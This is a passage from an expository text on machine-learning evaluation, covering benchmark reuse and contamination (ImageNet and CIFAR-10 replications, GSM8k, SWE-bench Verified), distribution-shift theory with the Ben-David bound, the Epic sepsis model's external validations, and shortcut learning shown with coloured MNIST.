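| CIFAR-10 | VGG, a widely used network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
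| ImageNet | Best in the study | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The researchers put the loss on ImageNet at about five years of progress. Yet the models stayed in almost the same order, and straight lines fitted the results well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$
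$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet.

### Three possible causes of the drop

Call the old test set $T$, drawn from $P$, and the new one $T'$, drawn from a distribution $P'$ that may differ from $P$ despite everyone's efforts. Recht and colleagues split the increase in a model's error into three parts:

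$$\hat R_{T'} - \hat R_T = \underbrace{(R_P - \hat R_T)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(R_{P'} - R_P)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(\hat R_{T'} - R_{P'})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

The generalisation gap here is only the sampling error of the new test set. With 10,000 images, that error is about one point either way, so it can't explain an eleven-point drop.

The adaptivity and distribution gaps are harder to separate, and for a single model it's impossible, because nobody knows $R_P$. But a model from 2018 reflects far more tuning on the old test set than one from 2012, so the two explanations have different consequences across models. If tuning to particular test images had produced the higher scores, the newer models should lose much of their advantage on new images, and the fitted line should have a slope below 1, or be flat in the extreme case. Instead, the slope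 is above 1: a CIFAR-10 model that improves from 90% to 95% on the old test set improves from about 79% to 88% on the new one.

A harder test could produce a slope above 1 because it spreads out models that had all been close to the ceiling. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple case in which each model $j$ has a skill $s_j$, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the model is right with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed and every image gets harder by the same amount, then $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ falls by the same amount for every model. The figures in the table fit this surprisingly well. The fall is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best ImageNet model, although the best model is 26 points more accurate. Even if overfitting caused all of that difference, it would have lowered the best model's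 accuracy by only about 1.5 points. Recht and colleagues warn against treating this sketch as the true explanation.

Their argument has one gap, which they acknowledge. If tuning on a test set made every model, early or late, lose the same number of points on new data, the slope would not change. Ruling this out would require a second test set that the original creators had drawn from the same pool and kept hidden for years, and neither benchmark had one.

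The researchers offer two reasons why so much reuse may have done so little harm. The first is that a community's publishing habits may work much like the Ladder, an algorithm that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards. The Ladder limits what competitors learn from the test set by reporting a new score only when a model clearly beats the best so far. Similarly, nobody publishes the scores of the thousand useless models that the coin-flip trick requires. The second is that standard training methods may produce networks so similar that choosing among them by test score makes little difference. Recht and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 networks shared many of their errors, which fits the second explanation, but they had little evidence to favour either one.

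### Noise in how people chose the images

That left the distribution gap as the main remaining explanation, and ImageNet scores did depend on the choice of images. Recht and colleagues also built two easier test sets from the same Flickr pool. Accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when they used the ten images per class with the highest selection frequencies, and 3.2 points lower when they used images that at least 70% of workers had selected. On the set built to match the original, accuracy was 11.8 points lower. But this matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the original, so if anything it should have been slightly easier.

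Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in scores to the matching itself. With only about ten workers per image, a measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, whereas the Flickr candidates were of mixed quality. A candidate that eight out of ten workers had selected was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same count to be a mediocre image whose count was high by chance.

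They compare it to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time, so it will look the same as a coin that always lands heads. If you flip that fair coin ten more times, it will probably land heads about five times.

When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. They also repeated the matching on the 2019 data with five workers per image instead of ten, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise caused the gap.

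They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the images by the new workers' counts reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but those counts are noisy too, so this correction was too small. A standard statistical correction for such bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. So about eight of the 11.7 points came from images that were also harder for people to recognise.

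Adaptive overfitting could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could other factors. The correction ignores that some workers tick more images than others regardless of what the images show. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. If so, the original images have met both the old and the new standards, while their replacements have met only the new ones.

The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. Engstrom and colleagues calculate that the ImageNet slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. At the low end of that range, 0.92, about two of the 26 points by which the best model beat AlexNet would not have carried over to new images. The evidence now allows a little overfitting, where the original analysis seemed to allow none, but far less than if the field had spent years memorising its test set. The correction doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10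 slope of 1.69, which came from a different selection process.

### Leakage

Reusing a test set affects a model only through people's choices. Leakage is more direct, because information about the test examples gets into the training data by mistake, as when a random split puts the same speaker in both the training and test sets. Recht and colleagues found that about 800 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images were near-duplicates of training images, typically showing the same object in the same pose with a different zoom or colour balance. Most classifiers got 99% to 100% of these right.

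The effect on the score is easy to calculate. For a model with 93% accuracy overall, perfect accuracy on the duplicated 8% and accuracy $a$ on the rest,

$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.924$$

Leakage therefore added 0.6 points to the score, whereas models of this kind lost 8 or 9 points on the new images. The same 8% leakage would have added four points to the score of a weaker model that got only half of the other images right.

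### Contamination in language models

Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, which includes benchmarks, their answers and discussions of both. Researchers call it contamination when the training data includes test items. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, describes contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith.

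In a small controlled experiment, *CoEval* (2026) trained a tiny model to memorise 200 public science questions and compared it with GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model without that training. The tiny model scored 100% on the memorised questions and GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. The fresh questions were somewhat harder, since the tiny model had scored 10 points lower on them even before the training, so memorisation accounts for about 16 of the 26 points it lost. A hundred questions are too few to be sure which model is better, but the memorised questions alone would have ranked the tiny model well ahead.

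In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for contamination in real language models by building a new test set, as the ImageNet replication had done for images. They modelled it on GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school maths problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from any language model, and the researchers matched them to the originals by number of steps and size of answer. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k also scored about the same on both tests, which suggests that the new one wasn't harder.

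The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, and several families, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral, scored lower at almost every model size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time lost little or nothing, and Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved over half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

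The newest evidence is more worrying, at least for some models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with the official solutions, including the misspelling "examble".

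Qin and colleagues then marked every reproduced item as wrong and averaged the scores over 20 benchmarks. Two models lost 1.3 and 1.5 points, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0, and ERNIE lost 16.6, which moved it from first of the four to last. This rule can overstate the effect of contamination or understate it, so the adjusted scores don't estimate what the models would have scored without contamination. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, but a model that can program at all would have solved more of the problems than that unaided. A model may also have learned from test items that it doesn't reproduce word for word, and the rule leaves those scores unchanged.

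Qin and colleagues also tested coding agents on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks that, according to Epoch AI, people wrote from scratch to limit contamination. On 89 of these tasks, small changes to the requirements or starting code cut the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Qin and colleagues treat this as a sign that developers had optimised for the benchmark, which they distinguish from training on its test items. Developers can optimise for a benchmark by training on similar tasks or by guessing what the grader rewards. Without a model known to be free of such tuning for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the drop occurred because the changed tasks were harder.

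### Can a contaminated score be corrected?

Dropping memorised items from a test may not correct the score, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. Suppose a test has 50 easy items, of which a model would normally get 90% right, and 50 hard ones, of which it would get 30% right. Its clean score is 60%. If it has memorised 40 of the hard items, it gets those 40 right, along with 45 easy items and 3 of the other hard ones, and scores 88%. Dropping the memorised items leaves 48 right out of 60, or 80%, which is still too high because most of the remaining items are easy. Marking the memorised items as wrong gives 48%, which is too low.

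To get back to 60%, one has to estimate what the model would have done with the memorised items. If $c_i$ is the probability that item $i$ is contaminated, $q_i$ the probability that an uncontaminated model would get it right, and $y_i$ is 1 or 0 for the answer it actually gave, the corrected score is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i q_i + (1-c_i)\,y_i\big]$$

In the example, this replaces the 40 memorised answers with 12 expected correct ones, and 48 plus 12 is 60.

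The values of $c_i$ and $q_i$ are hard to determine. Wei and colleagues propose that developers put some test items into the training data at known rates and use them to calibrate a detector of memorisation. As few as ten items were enough to calibrate simple detectors. In their experiments, detection was nearly perfect for items the model had been trained on at least 64 times, but little better than guessing for items it had been trained on once. The method also works only if the company that trains the model cooperates.

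### A benchmark with both problems

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI systems write software. It consists of 500 problems drawn from bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes tests it can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on it.

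The company had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imported a function, `get_annotation`, whose name appeared nowhere in the problem. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Because the auditors picked problems that a model had failed to solve consistently, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems they found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, compared with the best published score of 80.9%.

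OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem statement didn't, apparently because the model had memorized the project's release notes. When OpenAI used another model to probe for memorized material, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of fixes or problem descriptions, sometimes word for word.

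Faulty tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, but the two don't cancel out, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass the tests that reject other correct solutions. OpenAI judged that as scores approached the ceiling, differences between models increasingly reflected their exposure to the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports a further drop on code from private companies. GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on the public problems to 14.9% on the private ones. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%, which put it ahead of GPT-5. Private code is less likely to be in the training data, but it may also be harder to work on.

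A fresh test doesn't always expose contamination, either. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French language models, some of which were deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. The contaminated models did not get perfect scores on those tests, and they improved on some benchmarks left out of that training, by up to 17 points in one case. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also cautions that a recent publication date doesn't by itself make a test set clean.

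### How much of the deployment gap is this?

For image classifiers, test-set reuse and leakage explain little of the drop in scores on new data. Near-duplicates added less than a point on CIFAR-10, and overfitting can account for at most part of the 3.6 points still unexplained on ImageNet. Contamination may raise some language models' scores by a point or two and others' by more than ten, and a buyer can't tell from the published score alone how much a particular model's score was raised.

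Even a score unaffected by test-set reuse would only be a good estimate of $R_P$, the risk on the distribution that the test came from. The new photographs and maths problems were meant to resemble an old test set. Recht and colleagues' three ImageNet replacements all had correct labels and came from the same website, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, depending on how easily people had recognised the images. Deployment data isn't chosen to resemble the test set, and it can differ from it far more than these replacements differed from each other.

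## How does performance change when the data change?

Let $P$ be the distribution that the test set came from and $Q$ the one that the model meets in deployment. The risk in deployment is

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]$$

This equation holds for any two numbers, but it separates what a test set can measure from what it can't. A test score estimates $R_P(f)$, and more test examples make that estimate more precise. The difference in brackets depends on $Q$, so more examples from $P$ don't narrow it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls this difference the price of changing distributions. It can be negative, since deployment inputs are sometimes easier than test inputs.

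### Covariate, label and concept shift

There are two ways to factor the joint distribution of inputs and answers:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes. The definitions below follow Zhao and Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*.

| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
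|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A university admits stronger students. High homework marks become more common, but a student with any given marks is as likely to pass the exam as before. |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Flu becomes rarer in summer, but the people who catch it have the same symptoms. |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Nothing in particular | Students start copying each other's homework, so the same marks go with a lower chance of passing. |

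It's easy to see why concept shift does harm, because the rule that the model learned is now wrong. Covariate shift is more puzzling, since the right answer to each input hasn't changed. But the model was never equally accurate on every input. If $e(x)$ is the probability that it gets input $x$ wrong, then

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[e(X)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[e(X)]$$

Covariate shift changes how often each $x$ occurs but does not change $e(x)$. The lopsided model from earlier is right on 97.9% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones. When unusual cases make up 5% of inputs, its accuracy is 95%. If their share rises to 30%, its accuracy falls to $0.7 \times 0.979 + 0.3 \times 0.40$, or about 80.5%, although neither the model nor any correct answer has changed.

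Groh (2022) argues in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* that most real shifts change the inputs, the answers and the relationship between the two at once. According to Zhao, the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is. In the flu example, perhaps only people with severe symptoms see a doctor in summer. The flu patients would then have different symptoms from those in winter, and the change would no longer be pure label shift.

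### When the disease becomes rarer

Suppose a diagnostic model flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). Its developer tests it on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A clinic then uses it on patients, only 5% of whom have the disease.

If this is pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. Writing $\pi$ for the prevalence, the share of patients who are sick, we get

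$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9\,\pi + 0.9\,(1-\pi) = 0.9$$

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

Accuracy is 90% whatever the prevalence. The share of alarms that are correct, which doctors call the positive predictive value, is $0.45/0.50 = 90\%$ in the developer's test and $0.045/0.14 \approx 32\%$ in the clinic. Out of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 50 are sick and the model finds 45 of them, but it also raises an alarm for 95 of the 950 healthy ones. A doctor who trusted alarms because nine out of ten had been right in the test would now be wrong about two thirds of them. (A silent model has become more trustworthy, though. Of the 860 patients without an alarm, 855 are healthy.)

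Accuracy stayed constant here only because sensitivity and specificity were equal. A model with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity would also be 90% accurate on the developer's test, but only 85.5% accurate at the clinic. At the clinic's 5% prevalence, a model that gave every patient a negative result would be 95% accurate.

Once the clinic knows its own prevalence, it can correct the probabilities. In the developer's test, the odds that a patient was sick were 1 to 1 before the test and 9 to 1 after an alarm. At the clinic, the odds before the test are 1 to 19, which is 19 times lower. The odds after an alarm are therefore also 19 times lower, or 9 to 19, which is again a probability of 32%. The correction works only if $P(X \mid Y)$ is unchanged.

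### What can be proved about a new distribution?

Measuring $R_Q$ directly takes labelled examples from deployment, which a developer often doesn't have. The best-known theoretical alternative is an upper bound by Shai Ben-David and his collaborators. In the form that Zhao gives, for yes-or-no questions and a model $f$ from a family of models $\mathcal{H}$, it is

$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda^*$$

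$R_P(f)$ is the ordinary risk, which the test set estimates.

The divergence term measures how differently the models in the family can disagree on the two sets of inputs:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \Big| \Pr_P[h(X)\ne h'(X)] - \Pr_Q[h(X)\ne h'(X)] \Big|$$

Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of the test inputs and some fraction of the deployment inputs. The term is the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. If one pair disagrees on 2% of the test inputs and 20% of the deployment inputs, the term is at least 0.18. No labels are needed, because the calculation only compares the models' predictions with each other.

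The last term is the lowest total error that any single model in the family has on both distributions:

$$\lambda^* = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]$$

It covers the case where no single rule fits both places. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a model might not transfer well even when the divergence is zero. In the homework example, copying might leave the distribution of marks unchanged. The divergence would be zero, but a rule that was right about last year's students would be wrong about many of this year's.

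The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda^*$.

1. Wherever $f$ is wrong on a deployment input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R_Q(f) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[f \ne h^*]$.
2. By definition of the divergence, $\Pr_Q[f \ne h^*]$ exceeds $\Pr_P[f \ne h^*]$ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)$.
3. On the old inputs, $f$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P[f \ne h^*] \le R_P(f) + R_P(h^*)$.

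The bound is the sum of these terms, so a model with 5% test error, a divergence term of 0.18 and a $\lambda^*$ of 0.04 has a deployment error of at most 27%.

The bound is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Calculating $\lambda^*$ requires labelled deployment data, which the developer lacks. A very flexible family of models also makes the divergence large. If the family contains two models that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one, the divergence term equals 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

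No training method can guarantee good performance in deployment without an assumption about $Q$. Suppose a set $A$ of inputs never occurs under $P$ but does occur in deployment, such as X-rays of children when all the training and test patients were adults. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, identical except that the correct answers on $A$ are opposite. Both worlds produce the same training and test data, so any training method returns the same model in both. Each of the model's answers on $A$ is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its overall error is therefore at least half of $Q(A)$, the share of deployment inputs that fall in $A$, in at least one of the worlds. If that share is 20%, no method can guarantee an error below 10%, however much data from $P$ it uses. The same argument applies to familiar inputs if concept shift is unlimited.

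Models can still do well on new kinds of input. Pneumonia may look much the same in children as in adults, in which case a model trained on adults could do quite well on children. But someone has to know or check that the two look alike, because they can't infer it from the model's test score on adults.

### How far do scores fall?

Some of the largest measured drops in performance came from changes that people would hardly notice. As Piratla recounts, Qiu and Yuille (2016) varied the angle from which a widely used object detector, Faster R-CNN, viewed a sofa. Its average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.1 to 1 depending on the angle. Piratla also cites a 2021 comparison of speech recognition systems by Awasthi and colleagues, in which the word error rate was 4% for American English and between 11% and 55% for Indian English accents.

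Such differences stay hidden when a benchmark contains mostly the easier kind of input. Groh describes Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The error rate was below 1% for light-skinned men and as high as 35% for dark-skinned women. The faces in the most common benchmarks were mostly light-skinned.

To study shifts more systematically, researchers built two kinds of benchmark. For the first, they corrupt ordinary test photographs, for example by adding noise, so they know exactly how strong the change is. For the second, they collect data in which a shift really happened. The best known of these is WILDS, which also has labels for contexts and subpopulations so that researchers can score each separately. Friedman and Chowers (2024) argue in *Control+Shift* that artificial changes may never occur in deployment, and that the size of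 a real shift is unknown, which makes it hard to relate the drop in accuracy to its cause.

Friedman and Chowers tried to get both realism and control by generating the images. An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a requested class, and each list can be treated as a point in a very large space. The researchers trained classifiers on pictures from one half of a sphere in that space and tested them on pictures from the same half after rotating it. A rotation of 45 degrees puts a quarter of the test region outside the training region. They defined the intensity of the shift as this share, and built two other kinds of shift similarly. They tested all three kinds on small pictures resembling CIFAR-10 and on pictures of ten ImageNet classes.

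Accuracy fell steadily as the intensity rose, even though the pictures looked much the same to a person. Training on randomly altered copies of the pictures, a standard technique called augmentation, raised accuracy and slowed the decline, but accuracy was still around 10% lower on the shifted pictures. For many models, the drop was roughly proportional to the average distance between a new picture and its nearest neighbour in the training set. This is encouraging, because it means that small shifts reduce accuracy only slightly. The experiment assumes that the generator still produces a recognisable cat when it draws one from an unusual region of the space. If it sometimes doesn't, some of the measured errors are due to the generator.

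### The Epic sepsis model

A fall in accuracy can do more harm in medicine than in labelling pictures of sofas. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that regularly uses a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC (the ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5) of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

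Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or above, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

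Label shift alone can't explain the lower AUC. AUC compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, so it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. It can change only if the patients within each group differ or if the groups are defined differently.

The definition of sepsis had certainly changed. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the study, explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to those used by US public health and insurance authorities. Under Epic's definition, a model does well by predicting what doctors will do, including their mistakes. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and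 when it starts. In the terms used here, a new definition of $Y$ is a concept shift, even if the patients are the same.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed more clearly how much the timing matters, using data from 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital. For each of three cut-off points, they calculated the AUC from patients' highest scores up to that point.

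| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff had begun to test for or treat sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model and the hospital are the same in every row. The AUC ranges from very good to slightly worse than guessing because the rows measure different things, and only the last tests whether the model adds to what the staff already know. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Some of the decline occurs simply because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information about each patient. Still, a hospital that bought the model to catch sepsis before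 its doctors did would have learned little from an AUC of 0.87.

The model's performance also depended on the patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's medical centre, describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's was due to the patients and how much to the definition.

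Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical. It said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the threshold for its own staff. This is a fair point about the number of false alarms. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

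Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The figure comes from the study, which found 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations, or about 38 for every such patient. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work each check takes and how many of the 183 would have done better with earlier treatment. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. Healthcare Innovation reports that use of the model there was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This association is weak evidence that the model saved lives, though a model with a poor AUC could still do so, if only by making staff think about sepsis more often.

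In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which is more flexible and which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

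| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold needed | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the model performed about as well as Epic had reported, or better. Its AUC was higher than reported at two sites and lower only at Michigan, by 0.01. The first version, run silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

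The differences between sites are still large enough to matter. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because the same score means different things at the two sites. A buyer comparing AUCs would also not see how many alarms are false. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but four out of five of its alarms are false because so few of its patients have sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity but Oregon's sepsis rate, about half would be false.

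The good result came after all four health systems had tuned the model on their own records, so the study doesn't show how the model performs without that step. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

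### Shifts that do little harm

A covariate shift barely lowers accuracy if the model is about as accurate on the inputs that become more common as on those that become less common. If a shift changes only the proportions of predefined groups, overall accuracy can't fall below the worst-group accuracy. Developers therefore have a reason to measure worst-group accuracy besides fairness to the people in that group.

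Shifts are also manageable when every kind of deployment input already occurs somewhere in the test set. If $P(Y \mid X)$ is unchanged, weighting each old example by how much more common it has become gives the new risk:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\!\left[\frac{Q(X)}{P(X)}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

For the lopsided model, the unusual cases get a weight of $0.30/0.05 = 6$ and the ordinary ones a weight of $0.70/0.95 \approx 0.74$, and the weighted accuracy is again 80.5%. The developer could have predicted the drop without labelling any new examples. Developers can also use these weights in training. Under the same assumption, *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a limit on how far a model trained this way can fall short of the best one for the new distribution. The limit depends on the size of the training set, the flexibility of the model and the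 divergence between the two distributions.

A large divergence gives some test examples extreme weights, which make the estimate unreliable. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.1% of a 10,000-example test set but 20% of the inputs in deployment. Each of its ten test examples then has a weight of 200, and together they determine a fifth of the result. If the test set has no examples of that kind, reweighting can't estimate performance on it.

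The harm from a given shift also depends on the model. The shift that lowers the lopsided model's score by 14.5 points has no effect on the even model's, although both models had the same test score.

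## Why can models with equal test scores behave differently in use?

The lopsided and even models are made up, but ordinary training produces pairs like them. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) selects models only by their error on the training examples. Using any cue that correlates with the right answer lowers that error, even if the cue is unrelated to what the developer wants the model to recognise. A test set from the same source contains the same cues in about the same proportions, so a model that relies on an unrelated cue still scores well.

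*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. If most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, the network can do well by calling green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Like the chest drain in the pneumothorax images, the background is a shortcut that predicts the answer in the training and test data but not in deployment.

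### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew exactly how well each cue predicts the answer. They started from the handwritten digits of MNIST:

1. Give each image the label 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. Flip a quarter of the labels at random, and treat the result as the correct answer. Somebody who reads every digit perfectly will now be right 75% of the time.
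3. Colour the digit green for label 0 and red for label 1, but use the wrong colour in a certain share of cases. This share is 20% in one training setting, 10% in a second, and 90% in the changed setting that the model meets later.

| Rule | First training setting | Second training setting | Both pooled equally | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

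The rule with the lowest risk on the pooled training data uses colour alone, and a rule that used both cues would do no better. The choice between the cues matters only when they disagree. Colour is right and shape wrong in $0.85 \times 0.25 \approx 21\%$ of cases, and the reverse happens in $0.15 \times 0.75 \approx 11\%$, so colour is right in almost two thirds of disagreements.

A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM was 87.4% accurate in the training settings and 17.1% accurate in the changed one. A network that saw only grey digits was about 73% accurate in both. (The 87.4% figure is above the 85% possible on fresh examples, probably because the first network had memorised some training images.)

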